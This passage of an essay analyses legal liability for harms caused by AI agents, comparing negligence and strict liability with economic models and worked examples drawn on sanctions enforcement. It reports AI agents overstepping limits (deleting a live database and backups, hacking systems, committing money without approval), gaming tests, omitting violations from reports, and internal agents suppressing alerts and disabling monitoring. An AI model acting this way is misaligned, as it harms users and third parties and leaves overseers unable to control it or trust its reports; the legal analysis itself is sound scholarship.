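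**Breach.** In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment and trying to fix a credential problem. The deletion took about nine seconds and included the backups stored nearby. According to Brinsa, PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, but the agent had access to a credential that let it delete live data, and nothing required a human to confirm the deletion.

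Suppose a car rental company had sued PocketOS over lost bookings. PocketOS could say that it had told the agent not to do such things, and in April 2026 many careful companies might have thought that was enough. The claimant would say that restricting the credential or keeping a separate backup would have cost very little, which is a strong argument under the Learned Hand test. It would also help the claimant that the founder, according to Wilk Auslander's *AI and the Law Series overview*, blamed "systemic failures" that had made the deletion "not only possible but inevitable". A court could still put much of the fault on the companies that supplied the coding tool and the cloud storage.

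The claimant's position is weaker when a precaution is expensive or few companies use it. Johnson reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many leading AI companies mainly rely on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. A defendant could therefore argue that it followed common industry practice. US courts can reject this defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held that tugboats without working radios were unseaworthy even though most tugs in the trade had none, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. But the claimant would need to convince a judge or jury that the industry was wrong, and both sides would probably hire expensive experts.

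To prove causation, the claimant has to show that proper care would have prevented the harm and that the harm was a foreseeable result of the carelessness. Yao argues that foreseeability is a serious obstacle because neither the developer nor the user can predict which route an agent will take. How serious it is depends largely on how specific the prediction has to be. OpenAI may not have expected its models to attack Hugging Face, but it had reason to expect that they might look for unintended ways to pass the hacking test. Two months before the break-in, the paper introducing that test reported that GPT-5.5 had captured 210 targets, but that 90 of them didn't count because it had reached them through flaws other than the ones it was supposed to use. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* gives these figures and notes that some of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI. Anat Lior,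 a law professor at Drexel University, has proposed that courts judge foreseeability at this general level. Yao accepts that this helps to establish a duty of care, but objects that it doesn't settle how to divide the fault between several parties.

Foreseeability also gets easier to prove over time. Calo told eNCA that OpenAI could point to the lack of precedent but later defendants could not, because proving foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". Negligence is therefore weakest against the first harm of its kind, and because AI agents change quickly, there may be many such harms.

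It can be just as hard to show that care would have made a difference. Suppose the payment agent's route causes a customer to lose a $100,000 order, and the bank carelessly left out a human check that would have caught 40% of such routes. The missing check probably did not cause this loss, so the customer gets nothing under the ordinary rule. Herbosch suggests borrowing the "loss of chance" approach from medical malpractice, in which the court multiplies the harm by the probability that the carelessness caused it, so the bank would owe $40,000. The EU considered a different remedy, a presumption that a proven fault had caused the harm, but did not adopt it.

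Logs should help establish both breach and causation. Yao would treat the record of the interaction as the main evidence and use it to find when the agent left its authorized task. In one of Yao's examples, Sebastian Heyneman wanted a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and overnight his agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. A log could show when the agent moved from asking for meetings to promising money, and whether it asked Heyneman first.

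But the defendant usually has the log. California alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and a private claimant has fewer powers than a state attorney general. The log may also be incomplete. According to Boone, OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

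Negligence requires damage, so a claim fails if nobody suffered a loss, however careless the defendant was. PocketOS recovered its data from its cloud provider's disaster backups. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that an agent in Australia allegedly hacked a booking system to get its user into a full fitness class and bumped someone else. Nobody is likely to sue over a missed class. Nobody would sue over the payment agent's forbidden transfers either if they all arrived, so the bank could be careless for years without facing a claim.

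### Negligence enforced by a regulator

A regulator can avoid some of these problems by requiring reasonable precautions directly. The best-known example in automated trading is the US stockbroker Knight Capital. On August 1, 2012, its order-routing software sent more than four million orders to the market in about 45 minutes while processing just 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million.

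The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers with direct market access to have risk controls that are "reasonably designed" to limit their financial exposure and keep them within the rules. In October 2013 it fined Knight $12 million in its first case under that rule. The SEC found that a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and that Knight had no written procedure requiring anyone to check the work. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, and nobody acted on them.

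The SEC had to prove that Knight's controls were inadequate, not that Knight meant to send the orders or that they had harmed an investor. This was not difficult, because a second technician or someone reading the emails might have prevented the loss. If the same accident had happened despite well-designed controls, Knight would have had a good defense.

Knight's own loss was about 38 times the fine, so brokers had a strong reason to improve their controls even without the SEC. A bank that uses the payment agent saves money when the agent takes the forbidden route, so its incentive to improve controls has to come mostly from the penalty.

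A "reasonably designed" standard also requires a regulator that knows what good design looks like. Regulators understand checks on the number or value of orders well, but they are still learning which limits work for an agent that can search for new routes. A rule that listed today's best practices might be out of date within a year.

### In defense of negligence

US law imposes strict liability for a few activities, such as keeping wild animals. Under the traditional rule, the owner pays for harm the animal does even if its cage was locked. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, described a less strict version to Tucker, in which an owner who leaves a tiger's cage unlocked is responsible for what the tiger does. He thought this was a decent way to think about AI models. Calo told Axios that, under current law, courts are unlikely to apply strict liability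 to AI makers if they see AI as socially useful.

Calo argues that negligence liability could still push AI companies toward better testing and controls, as it has already done in computer security. The comparison is good because computer security also began without settled standards and faced constantly changing attacks. For about two decades the FTC has brought cases against companies with unreasonable data security, and its settlements have given other companies a rough idea of what to do. However, many breaches still occur. Insurance, customers' demands and breach-notification laws also pushed companies to improve, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from negligence liability.

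Another advantage of negligence is that a company learns what it did wrong. If a court found PocketOS careless for leaving a powerful credential within an agent's reach, every other deployer would learn to avoid that mistake. Under strict liability, a company learns only that it must pay, unless an agency explains what went wrong, as OFAC does in its settlements.

"Courts need not always pierce the black box to assign liability," Lior told Axios. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that event alone, without the underlying data. This resembles the old doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". Under that doctrine, a court may infer negligence if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily doesn't happen without negligence and the defendant controlled whatever caused it. The defendant can then try to show that it was careful.

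This inference would work well for some violations by the payment agent and badly for others. Software can reliably reject a bank whose exact name is on the blocked list, so a payment through that bank suggests that someone was careless. The agent might instead find a newly formed company that is on no list but is blocked because a blocked bank owns half of it, and a careful deployer could easily miss that. Even the best-behaved agent in Gray Swan's tests cheated in 0.8% of runs, so a court could not infer from misbehavior alone that the deployer had chosen or supervised its agent badly.

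### Proving a case against the bank

Under an intent standard, the government would look for an email or testimony showing that a manager had seen the route. Under a recklessness standard, it would also look for warnings that the bank had consciously ignored. Under negligence, a customer would need to prove all four elements, or a regulator would need a rule like the SEC's and proof that the bank's controls fell short of it. Either would need evidence about the model, its instructions, its permissions, its test results and what other banks were doing at the time. Under strict liability, OFAC usually needs little more than the transfer records and the blocked list.

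The likely outcomes in the table assume that a regulator enforces the negligence standard, so the lack of a victim doesn't matter.

| What went wrong | Intent | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank had no screening | Not liable, if nobody knew of the payments | Liable | Liable |
| Monitoring software flagged the route, and a manager left the alert unread for a month | Probably not liable, unless the manager avoided reading it on purpose | Liable | Liable |
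| The blocked list in the software was one day old | Not liable | Unclear, because it depends on how quickly careful banks update | Liable |
| The agent found an unlisted company that a blocked bank owned | Not liable | Probably not liable | Liable |

In the first two rows, negligence and strict liability lead to the same result, although the regulator has more to prove under negligence. A negligence case would be most expensive in the third row, because the bank and the regulator would argue about whether a one-day delay was reasonable. In the last row, a bank that took reasonable precautions can keep the savings from a forbidden route under negligence, but could still face a penalty under strict liability.

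## When does strict liability produce better limits on an agent than negligence?

Under strict liability, a bank can be penalized even if it was careful. The possible penalty improves the bank's limits on its agent only if it changes something the bank decides. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) worked out which decisions it changes by separating the care level (how much precaution someone takes each time they do something) from the activity level (how often and how widely they do it). If courts make no mistakes, both rules lead to the same care, but negligence leads to too much activity.

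### Why care is the same under both rules

Suppose a deployer spends x on checks for every 1,000 payments its agent makes. The chance of harm, p(x), falls as the deployer spends more, and h is the size of the harm. As Shavell (2005) put it in *Liability for Accidents*, a later survey of the field, the best level of care is the one that minimizes the cost of the care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x)h

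The deployer in this example can choose no checks, light checks (software compares each route with the blocked list) or heavy checks (an employee also approves every payment). All amounts are in dollars per 1,000 payments, and the harm falls on people outside the company.

| Checks | Cost of checks | Expected harm left | Total cost to society | Deployer's cost, strict liability | Deployer's cost, negligence |
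|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Light | 20 | 40 | **60** | **60** | **20** |
| Heavy | 70 | 20 | 90 | 90 | 70 |

Light checks are best for society because heavy checks would cost another $50 and prevent only another $20 of harm. Under strict liability, the deployer pays for the checks and for all the harm, so its costs match society's and it chooses light checks.

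Under negligence, a court that knows these figures treats light checks as due care. A deployer with no checks would have to pay for $100 of harm, and one with heavy checks would spend $70 when $20 is enough to avoid liability. So the deployer again chooses light checks.

This doesn't depend on the numbers, as long as the court requires the best level of care, x*. Spending more than x* gains the deployer nothing, because x* already protects it from liability. If it spends less, its expected cost is x + p(x)h, which can't be lower than x* + p(x*)h and is therefore more than x* alone. Shavell credits the result to the economist John Prather Brown, who published it in 1973. If care were the deployer's only decision and courts were perfect, strict liability would have no advantage over negligence.

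### How much work the agent does

The deployer also decides how many payments its agent makes. Suppose it can take on another 1,000 payments that would earn it $50 before the cost of checks. Under negligence, it spends $20 on light checks, keeps $30 and accepts the work. But the payments also cause other people $40 of expected harm, so society loses $10. Under strict liability, the deployer would have to pay for that harm too, so it would expect to lose $10 and would turn the work down.

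In general, if the agent handles z batches of payments and the deployer's benefit from them is b(z), society wants to maximize

b(z) − z(x + p(x)h)

A strictly liable deployer maximizes the same thing. A careful deployer under negligence maximizes b(z) − zx*, which leaves out the remaining harm. In the example, the careful deployer accepts every batch that earns more than $20, although only batches that earn more than $60 are worth having.

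The gap between those two figures is the $40 of harm that remains after due care. If light checks left only $1 of harm, the figures would be $20 and $21, and the choice of rule would hardly matter. Strict liability therefore has the largest advantage when even a careful deployer's agent does a lot of harm.

In Shavell's example, a careful driver under negligence has no reason to think of pedestrians before going for a drive "on a mere whim". Similarly, once a deployer of AI agents has automated its checks, another 1,000 runs may cost it very little, so under negligence they are worth doing even if they earn very little.

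For businesses, the effect also works through prices. Shavell describes taxi drivers who take due care and so have no liability costs. Competition keeps their fares low, passengers take too many rides, and more pedestrians get hurt. Under negligence, if banks compete on agent-run transfers, their fees will likewise leave out the remaining harm, and customers will order transfers they wouldn't buy at a price that included it.

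A court could in principle rule that a deployer was careless to make so many payments. Shavell thought courts would struggle to make such rulings, because they would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive or how much an industry ought to produce. They would need to know what each extra mile or product was worth, which isn't necessary for judging whether someone drove carefully.

Negligence can also lead to too little activity. Weil's *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* gives an example from the legal scholars David Gilo and Ehud Guttel. A factory earns $1,000 at low output and does $110 of harm. At high output it earns $1,100 and does $130 of harm. A taller smokestack would cost $120 and prevent all the harm. A court would require the smokestack only at high output, where the harm exceeds the cost of the smokestack. The factory therefore stays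 at low output and keeps $1,000, because expanding and building the smokestack would leave it with $980. Expanding would be better for society, because low output is worth only $890 after subtracting the harm.

A deployer could similarly keep its agent's workload just below the level at which a court would expect an expensive monitoring system. Strict liability would remove the reason to do this, because the deployer would also pay for harm the agent caused below that level.

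### Which limits can a court judge?

This theory applies to more than the number of payments. Shavell points out that activity causes a problem only because courts leave it out of the standard of due care, and that anything else they leave out causes the same problem. One example is how much a company spends on research into safer technology. Another, from Shavell's survey, is how often a driver looks in the mirror, which a court can't observe.

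The limits on an AI agent can be sorted the same way, by whether a court would examine them. The sorting below is an inference from Shavell's theory, which was not written about AI, and no court or study has established it.

| The deployer's decision | Would a court examine it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before launch | Usually | Experts can compare the test records with what other deployers do |
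| Approval steps | Usually | A court can ask what one more approval would have cost and prevented |
| Breadth of permissions | Sometimes | One needless credential is easy to criticize, but the value of access to 50 systems is hard to judge |
| Number of runs | Rarely | A court would need to know what each run was worth |
| How hard the deployer pushes the agent toward its goal | Rarely | Demanding results is ordinary management |
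| Using an agent instead of simpler software | Rarely | A court would have to compare two ways of running the business |

If courts judge testing and approval steps well, strict liability gives a deployer little extra reason to have them. The argument for strict liability is strongest when the risk comes from an agent's broad permissions, large number of runs or pressure to finish.

Pressure is a good example because its effect is measurable. Lee and colleagues found that agents under pressure to finish broke the rule about 35% more often. If the harm in the payment example rose in the same proportion, the $40 that remains after light checks would rise to about $54. Suppose the pressure also earned the deployer $10 per 1,000 payments because the agent gave up less often. Under negligence, the deployer would apply the pressure, since a court is unlikely to call a firm instruction careless.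 Under strict liability, it would not, because the added $14 in liability would exceed the $10 gain.

An agent's permissions resemble what Weil calls the "mode" of an activity, such as the type of car someone drives. A careful driver of a large SUV is more dangerous to pedestrians than an equally careful driver of a small car, but courts almost never ask whether the driver's reasons for choosing the SUV outweighed the extra risk. Similarly, an agent that can reach every account at a bank may pass the same tests as an agent that can reach only one, but it can do far more harm if it fails.

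Courts may get better at judging some of these decisions. A case against PocketOS, whose agent deleted a live database, would be about permissions, and a court could easily see that the agent didn't need the credential it used. Regulators already require brokers to limit the orders their software can send. As courts learn what permissions a payment agent normally needs, they could judge those permissions under negligence, and strict liability would lose part of its advantage. It is much harder to see how courts would learn how many times an agent should be run.

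US courts also restrict strict liability in a way that fits this theory badly. They generally require an activity to be dangerous even when people take reasonable care, and to be uncommon. Shavell (2018) argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that the second requirement is an error. Under that requirement, the legal case for strict liability for AI agents would weaken as more companies used them, even though the harm that remains after due care would be growing.

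### When courts get the standard wrong

So far we have assumed that the court knows the right level of care. To see what happens if it gets this wrong, we now add medium checks, which cost $30 and leave $35 of harm. Their total of $65 makes them slightly worse for society than light checks.

If the court wrongly accepts no checks as due care, the deployer spends nothing and society bears $100 of harm. If the court wrongly requires medium checks, the deployer complies, because medium checks cost it $30, while using light checks and paying for the harm would cost it $60. Society's cost is then $65, only $5 more than the minimum.

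A court that requires heavy checks does less damage still. Complying would cost the deployer $70, so it uses light checks, accepts that it is negligent and pays for the harm, at a total cost of $60. It is then in effect strictly liable, and it also turns down the extra batch that would earn $50. In this example, leniency is by far the most expensive mistake. Shavell's 1980 article even found that the best standard under negligence is usually somewhat higher than the ideal level of care, because expensive precautions make people do less of the activity.

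Courts can also misjudge care because they see only what happened on one occasion. Shavell's survey gives the example of a generally attentive driver who swerves because of a sneeze. An AI agent's behavior varies from run to run, and even good limits will sometimes fail. If courts inferred from one bad run that the limits were poor, careful deployers would sometimes be found negligent, and they would add more checks than are worthwhile to protect themselves.

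Strict liability avoids all of these mistakes about care. The court must still measure the harm correctly, because the deployer's decisions depend on what it expects to pay.

### When the deployer can't predict the standard

Even an accurate court causes a problem if nobody knows in advance what it will require. No court has yet said how much testing a payment agent needs, so a deployer can only guess. *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986) shows that this kind of uncertainty can make people too careful. The mathematics is also in an earlier working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985).

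Uncertainty affects the deployer in two opposite ways. It might escape liability even if it is careless, which makes care less valuable. But each extra precaution also improves its chance of paying nothing at all, which makes care more valuable. In the working paper, the deployer chooses how much risk to take. At the level that is best for society, its gain from taking slightly more risk is

(1 − F)L′ − F′L

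Here L is the expected harm, F is the chance that the court finds the deployer liable, and L′ and F′ are how much each rises with the extra risk. The deployer takes too much risk if the result is positive and is too careful if it is negative.

Either can happen in the payment example. Suppose the deployer thinks a court would find it careless 50% of the time with light checks but only 10% of the time with medium ones. Light checks then cost it $20 plus half of $40, for a total of $40. Medium checks cost it $30 plus a tenth of $35, for a total of $33.50, so the deployer chooses medium checks and is slightly too careful.

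Now suppose evidence is so hard to get that a deployer loses only 20% of the time if it runs no checks and 10% of the time if it runs light ones. On average, running no checks costs the deployer $20 and running light checks costs $24, so it runs none, and society bears the full $100. This is the more worrying case for AI agents, because the deployer usually holds the logs.

The way courts calculate damages also affects how much care people take. Calfee and Craswell found that if people pay only for the extra harm their carelessness caused, uncertainty never makes them too careful, and they take too little care whenever they have some chance of escaping liability. The "loss of chance" approach that Herbosch suggests is similar because it scales damages to the chance that carelessness caused the harm. It therefore wouldn't fully correct the bank's incentives while the standard remained unclear.

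Pure strict liability removes the uncertainty about due care. OFAC's version restores some of it, because the base penalty jumps if OFAC considers a case egregious, a judgment that depends largely on fault. In Calfee and Craswell's model, people have the strongest reason to be too careful when a slight violation of the standard is very expensive. A bank unsure where OFAC draws the line might therefore block many lawful transfers, even though OFAC expects most cases to be non-egregious.

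Large companies often dislike this sort of uncertainty more than they dislike strict rules. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that it is rational for such companies to accept less favorable rules if the rules are clear. So some deployers might prefer a predictable penalty for every violation to a negligence standard they would usually meet.

### When the deployer knows more than the court

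To judge care, a court needs to know how well each precaution works, and the deployer often knows this much better.

Suppose a bank's own trials show that light checks barely work on its agent, leaving $90 of harm per 1,000 payments instead of $40, while heavy checks still leave $20. Heavy checks are now the best choice, at a total of $90 in checks and harm, compared with $110 for light checks and $100 for none. But the court relies on industry figures and still accepts light checks as due care, so the bank has no financial reason under negligence to act on what it learned. Strict liability leads it to buy heavy checks and give up any work that earns less than $90 per 1,000 payments.

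This advantage disappears if the bank knows no more than the court. A small company that buys a finished agent may not know how often the agent breaks rules, and strict liability can't make the company respond to a risk it doesn't know about. Expecting to pay for violations does give the company a reason to find out, but how strong a reason depends on how the law treats what the company learns.

Strict liability could also cost either more or less to administer than negligence. According to Shavell's survey, it should lead to more claims, because victims can win even against careful defendants, but each claim should cost less, because nobody has to prove carelessness. Negligence cases about AI agents are probably unusually expensive, though, because they need expert evidence.

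### When victims can take precautions too

The strongest economic objection to strict liability is that it gives victims less reason to take care. If an agent's deployer must compensate a website for every break-in by the agent, the website has less reason to secure its servers. The usual solution is a defense of contributory negligence, under which careless victims get nothing. With that defense, both sides take the right amount of care if courts set both standards correctly.

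The defense still doesn't lead victims to choose the right level of activity. A website that meets the standard gets full compensation, so it may open more of its systems to automated visitors than is sensible. Shavell's 1980 article proved that no liability rule based on care and harm can lead both sides to choose the right level, because each would have to bear the whole loss, and a payment from one to the other can't achieve that. Strict liability is therefore better than negligence only when limiting injurers' activity matters more than limiting victims' activity.

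Strict liability is easier to justify when the people harmed don't know that an agent is involved, because they can do little to avoid the loss. A company that loses an order because a bank's agent chose a blocked intermediary is in this position. The answer is less clear when a business deliberately connects its systems to other companies' agents and decides how much access to give them.

Sanctions penalties avoid this trade-off because the money goes to the government. Shavell notes in a footnote to his survey that both sides choose the right levels of care and activity if injurers pay the state for the harm and victims bear their own losses. The bank then has a reason to limit its agent, and its customers still have a reason to protect themselves. But victims receive no compensation. This matters little for most sanctions violations, but it would matter a great deal to a company whose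 database an agent had deleted.

Customers, unlike strangers, can take their business elsewhere. Shavell found that if customers know how risky each seller is, sellers take the right amount of care and do the right amount of business even without liability. If customers know only the average risk, sellers need some liability to make them careful, and negligence is enough. If customers misjudge the average risk, only strict liability leads to the right amount of both care and business.

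Weil would keep negligence for harm to customers who chose to deal with the injurer. That may be reasonable for a company that tests an agent before buying it. It is less convincing for a bank's retail customers, who can't see how the bank's agent picks routes and probably don't know how often it picks a bad one.

### Should deployers face negligence instead?

Scholars who have applied this theory to AI mostly favor strict liability for developers but not for deployers. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) recognizes that negligence may fail to limit the amount of activity. Herbosch initially finds strict liability necessary for both developers and deployers when the victim, such as a cyclist hit by a semi-autonomous car, had no choice about the AI system. But in the article's overall framework, Herbosch rejects it for deployers because it "lacks the necessary flexibility".

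Herbosch would instead raise the deployer's duty of care according to how much it knows. A doctor who uses a simple classification tool and understands its error rate would face something close to strict liability. The owner of an autonomous car would face a lower standard, because nobody could understand every way the car might fail. This is sensible for individuals and small companies that can't evaluate what they buy. A bank that can run its agent through thousands of trials would face a standard close to strict liability.

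Even so, a very high standard of care differs from strict liability because a bank that meets it pays nothing for the harm that remains. The bank therefore still has no reason to consider that harm when it decides how many payments the agent should make. Herbosch also notes that the Learned Hand test caps the deployer's duty, which may leave deployers with too little incentive. In the payment example, the test requires only light checks, so the deployer has no incentive to consider the other $40.

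Li, Faure and Havu (2022), in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, reach a similar conclusion for European law. They would hold backend operators, which provide continuing services such as data and cloud computing, strictly liable. Frontend operators, which decide when and how to use the system, include most deployers. They would be strictly liable only if the possible harm was severe and they had substantial control over the system. Otherwise, they would be liable only if they were at fault. A bank that hosted its own agent and supplied its data might be both a backend and a frontend operator.

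Their main reason is that strict liability could discourage valuable uses of AI without preventing much harm. In Shavell's model, it discourages only uses that do more harm than good. The worry is justified only if the deployer has to pay more than the harm it causes or if other people receive much of the benefit, and both are possible with AI agents.

Li, Faure and Havu also argue that a more autonomous system leaves fewer decisions to its operator, so making the operator pay prevents fewer accidents. This is persuasive for someone riding in a self-driving car, who can do little besides maintain and update it, but much less so for a bank. With an autonomous payment agent, the bank's staff approve fewer individual payments, but the bank still decides which accounts the agent can reach, how many payments it makes and how hard to push it. As agents become more autonomous, these decisions account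 for more of the deployer's influence over the harm, and they are the decisions that negligence controls worst.

The exception for severe risks could also miss a lot of harm from agents. Li, Faure and Havu note that the law has traditionally reserved the "high-risk" label for a few things, such as dangerous chemicals and nuclear plants. No single payment in the example is dangerous in that sense. With light checks, each payment still causes four cents of harm on average. But an agent that makes a million payments a day would cause $40,000 of harm daily, and a careful deployer would pay for none of it under negligence.

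## Does strict liability make a company look for its own agents' violations?

A company that monitors its AI agents can raise its chance of getting caught for their violations, because monitoring produces evidence that the authorities may obtain. The economic case for strict liability usually treats that chance as fixed. In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, Arlen (1994) argued that strict liability can discourage companies from looking for their own violations because looking creates this evidence. Arlen was writing about crimes by employees, but the argument also applies to AI agents.

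### How monitoring can raise the expected fine

Suppose the fine for a violation is 100. A company that doesn't monitor has a 10% chance of a violation, and the authority learns of 20% of violations. The company's expected fine is 10% × 20% × 100, or 2. Monitoring reduces the chance of a violation to 6%, but the authority then learns of 80% of violations.

| | Chance of a violation | Share that comes to light | Fine | Expected fine |
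|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 10% | 20% | 100 | **2.0** |
| Monitoring, no discount | 6% | 80% | 100 | **4.8** |
| Monitoring, disclosed violations pay half | 6% | 80% | 50 | **2.4** |
| Monitoring, disclosed violations pay a quarter | 6% | 80% | 25 | **1.2** |

Monitoring prevents four violations in ten, but without a discount for disclosure it more than doubles the company's expected fine, even before the cost of the monitoring itself. A company that cares only about money therefore won't monitor. Halving the fine for disclosed violations isn't enough, because the expected fine is still 2.4 with monitoring, compared with 2 without it. If the fine for disclosed violations is a quarter of the full fine, monitoring saves the company 0.8 in fines, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than that. Monitoring reduces the expected fine only when the fine for disclosed violations is less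 than about 42% of the full fine.

A larger fine makes the problem worse. If the fine doubles to 200, the company expects to pay 4 without monitoring and 9.6 with it. Without a discount, monitoring reduces the expected fine only if it cuts violations by a larger factor than it raises detection. Detection rises fourfold in the example, so monitoring would have to prevent more than three quarters of violations.

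Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, call the fall in violations the "deterrent effect" and the rise in detection the "liability enhancement effect". In their example, five employees break the law if nobody monitors them, and the government detects one violation in five. With monitoring, only three break the law, but the government detects half the violations, so the company expects to pay one and a half fines instead of one.

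This objection depends on the company's findings reaching the authorities. If the company could keep them secret, the authority would still find only 20% of violations, and monitoring would reduce the expected fine to 1.2 without any discount. Arlen and Kraakman give several reasons to doubt that companies can keep their findings secret. The government can subpoena their records, US companies have no Fifth Amendment right to withhold records that incriminate them, and some statutes offer rewards for reporting violations. Securities firms, for instance, may tape their brokers' calls to prevent fraud, and the government obtained evidence against one firm, Princeton Newport, from the firm's own documents and taped calls.

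Some precautions don't have this problem. Arlen and Kraakman distinguish preventive measures, which make violations harder or less rewarding, from policing measures, which make violations more likely to be discovered. Software that rejects a blocked bank is preventive. It stops forbidden payments without producing much evidence about the ones it misses, so strict liability gives a bank a good reason to install it. Logging, auditing, investigating and reporting are policing measures. Under pure strict liability, a bank might therefore spend heavily on blocking forbidden routes and as little as possible on finding out which ones its agent had already used.

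### Strict liability with a duty to look

One solution is to excuse companies that monitor, investigate and report properly, so that they wouldn't be penalized for the violations they find. But, as under negligence, they would pay nothing for the violations that still occurred, so they would do too much of the risky activity.

Arlen and Kraakman instead recommend a mixed regime, in which a company is liable without fault but pays a lower penalty if it monitors for violations and reports them. This residual penalty is never zero, and a company that neglects these duties pays a high default penalty instead. They set the residual penalty at h/p, where h is the harm from a violation and p is the chance that it comes to light when the company monitors properly. One suitable default penalty is h divided by the chance of detection without monitoring.

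If each violation in the example does 20 of harm, the default penalty is 20 ÷ 20% = 100 and the residual penalty is 20 ÷ 80% = 25, a quarter of the default, as in the table. Either way, the company expects to pay 20 for each violation, equal to the harm. Monitoring reduces the chance of a violation by four percentage points, which saves the company 4% × 20 = 0.8 in expected penalties. It prevents the same amount of harm, so the company monitors exactly when the benefit to society is worth the cost.

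Another way to encourage monitoring is to bar the government from using what the company finds. By the end of 1996, at least 18 US states gave companies' environmental audits some protection of this kind. Arlen and Kraakman objected that this also kept the evidence from being used against the employees responsible. Fines would also have to remain very large, and some companies couldn't pay them. For AI agents, a similar privilege could keep victims from getting the logs they need to prove negligence.

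A mixed regime requires a court or agency to judge how well a company monitored. *Organizational Misconduct* argues that courts and agencies know too little about which compliance programs work, so companies adopt largely cosmetic ones that reduce their liability without reducing misconduct. Arlen and Kraakman are more optimistic, arguing that a court only has to ask whether one more measure would have been worth its cost, not identify the ideal program. They also think that even a badly specified duty to monitor will produce some monitoring, while strict liability may produce none.

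Cosmetic compliance programs are a serious concern, but a company's monitoring of AI agents may be easier to judge than its monitoring of employees. An auditor could insert simulated forbidden payments into a copy of the agent's log and count how many the company's software and staff noticed. A company that noticed only 5% of them would have trouble claiming credit for its compliance program, even if its written policy was good.

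Arlen's later work also supports keeping some liability for companies with good programs. *Deterring Corporate Crime* (2022), which summarizes research by Arlen and Lewis Kornhauser, opposes exempting a company solely because its program appears effective. In *Battle for our Souls* (2023), Arlen and Kornhauser argue that corporate liability should remove the expected profit from misconduct and lead companies to detect it, report it and cooperate.

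### When it pays to report

A company that has found a violation can still keep quiet. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how large a discount it takes to make violators report. A violator that reports pays a reduced sanction, r, for certain. One that doesn't report has a chance p of paying the full sanction, s. The violator therefore reports if

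r ≤ p × s

With a full sanction of 100 and a 20% chance of detection, the reduced sanction must be 20 or less.

If the authority sets the fine for self-reporting at exactly 20, a violator expects to pay the same whether or not it reports. The discount therefore doesn't make violations more attractive, but it saves the authority work. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies have broken a rule, and the authority checks 20% of companies at random. Without self-reporting, it makes 200 checks. If the 100 violators report, it can still check 20% of the other 900 with only 180 checks. Violators that dislike risk also benefit, because they pay 20 for certain instead of facing a one-in-five chance of paying 100.

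The authority must process the reports, which could cost more than it saves if there are many reports of minor violations. When a commenter warned OFAC in 2009 that banks might report transactions that were probably lawful, OFAC replied that it preferred this to missing real violations. It might change its mind if monitoring software sent it thousands of doubtful alerts, although one report can cover a series of similar payments.

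In Kaplow and Shavell's model, violators know what they did. They acknowledge that some real violators don't, such as a firm that doesn't realize a chemical it uses is regulated. Deployers are often in this position because their agents may leave violations out of their final reports. A penalty discount for self-reporting is useful only if the deployer looks for violations, which is the step that concerned Arlen.

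A discount large enough to make a company look for violations may be too small to make it report them. In the monitoring example, the company would look if the fine for a disclosed violation were 25. But once it had found a violation, it would expect to pay less by keeping quiet, because a 20% chance of paying 100 is an expected fine of only 20. Arlen and Kraakman would solve this by raising the penalty for undisclosed violations to at least 25 ÷ 20%, or 125. Reducing the fine for disclosed violations to 20 would also work, but the company would then expect to pay only 80% × 20 = 16 for each violation, less than the harm it caused.

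Hiding a violation may be riskier than this, because once the company knows about it, there may be an internal report to subpoena or an employee willing to talk. If the authority had a 50% chance of finding a violation the company already knew about, a disclosed fine of 25 would be low enough.

### How well do OFAC's discounts fit?

OFAC's system resembles Arlen and Kraakman's mixed regime. Self-disclosure cuts the base penalty by at least half. For an ordinary $5,000 payment, it cuts the penalty to a quarter, the same reduction that makes monitoring worthwhile in the example.

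The discount can be much larger or smaller for other payments. The next table applies OFAC's penalty rules to several payment sizes. The last column sets the penalty for an undisclosed violation in each row equal to the fine of 100 in the monitoring example, where the expected fine without monitoring was 2.

| Payment | Base penalty if undisclosed | Base penalty if disclosed | Disclosed as a share of undisclosed | Expected fine with monitoring |
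|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $10,000 | $500 | 5% | 0.24 |
| $5,000 | $10,000 | $2,500 | 25% | 1.2 |
| $9,900 | $10,000 | $4,950 | 49.5% | 2.4 |
| $10,000 | $25,000 | $5,000 | 20% | 0.96 |
| $5,000, egregious case | $377,700 | $188,850 | 50% | 2.4 |

The penalty for an undisclosed violation rises in steps with the size of the payment, while the penalty for a disclosed one rises steadily. A bank therefore gets a much larger discount for disclosing a $10,000 payment than a $9,900 one, though OFAC is about equally likely to discover either. Under Kaplow and Shavell's model, the discount would depend on the chance of detection, so it would be larger the less evidence the authority had.

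Such a rule would be hard for OFAC to apply because it doesn't know how many violations it misses. A generous fixed discount may be the best it can do. In 2009, one commenter wanted a smaller gap between the penalties for disclosed and undisclosed ordinary cases. OFAC refused because it intended the gap as an extra incentive to disclose, and the monitoring example suggests it was right. The weaker discount in egregious cases could discourage some companies from looking for violations, although a company that looks early and fixes what it finds is less likely to have an egregious case.

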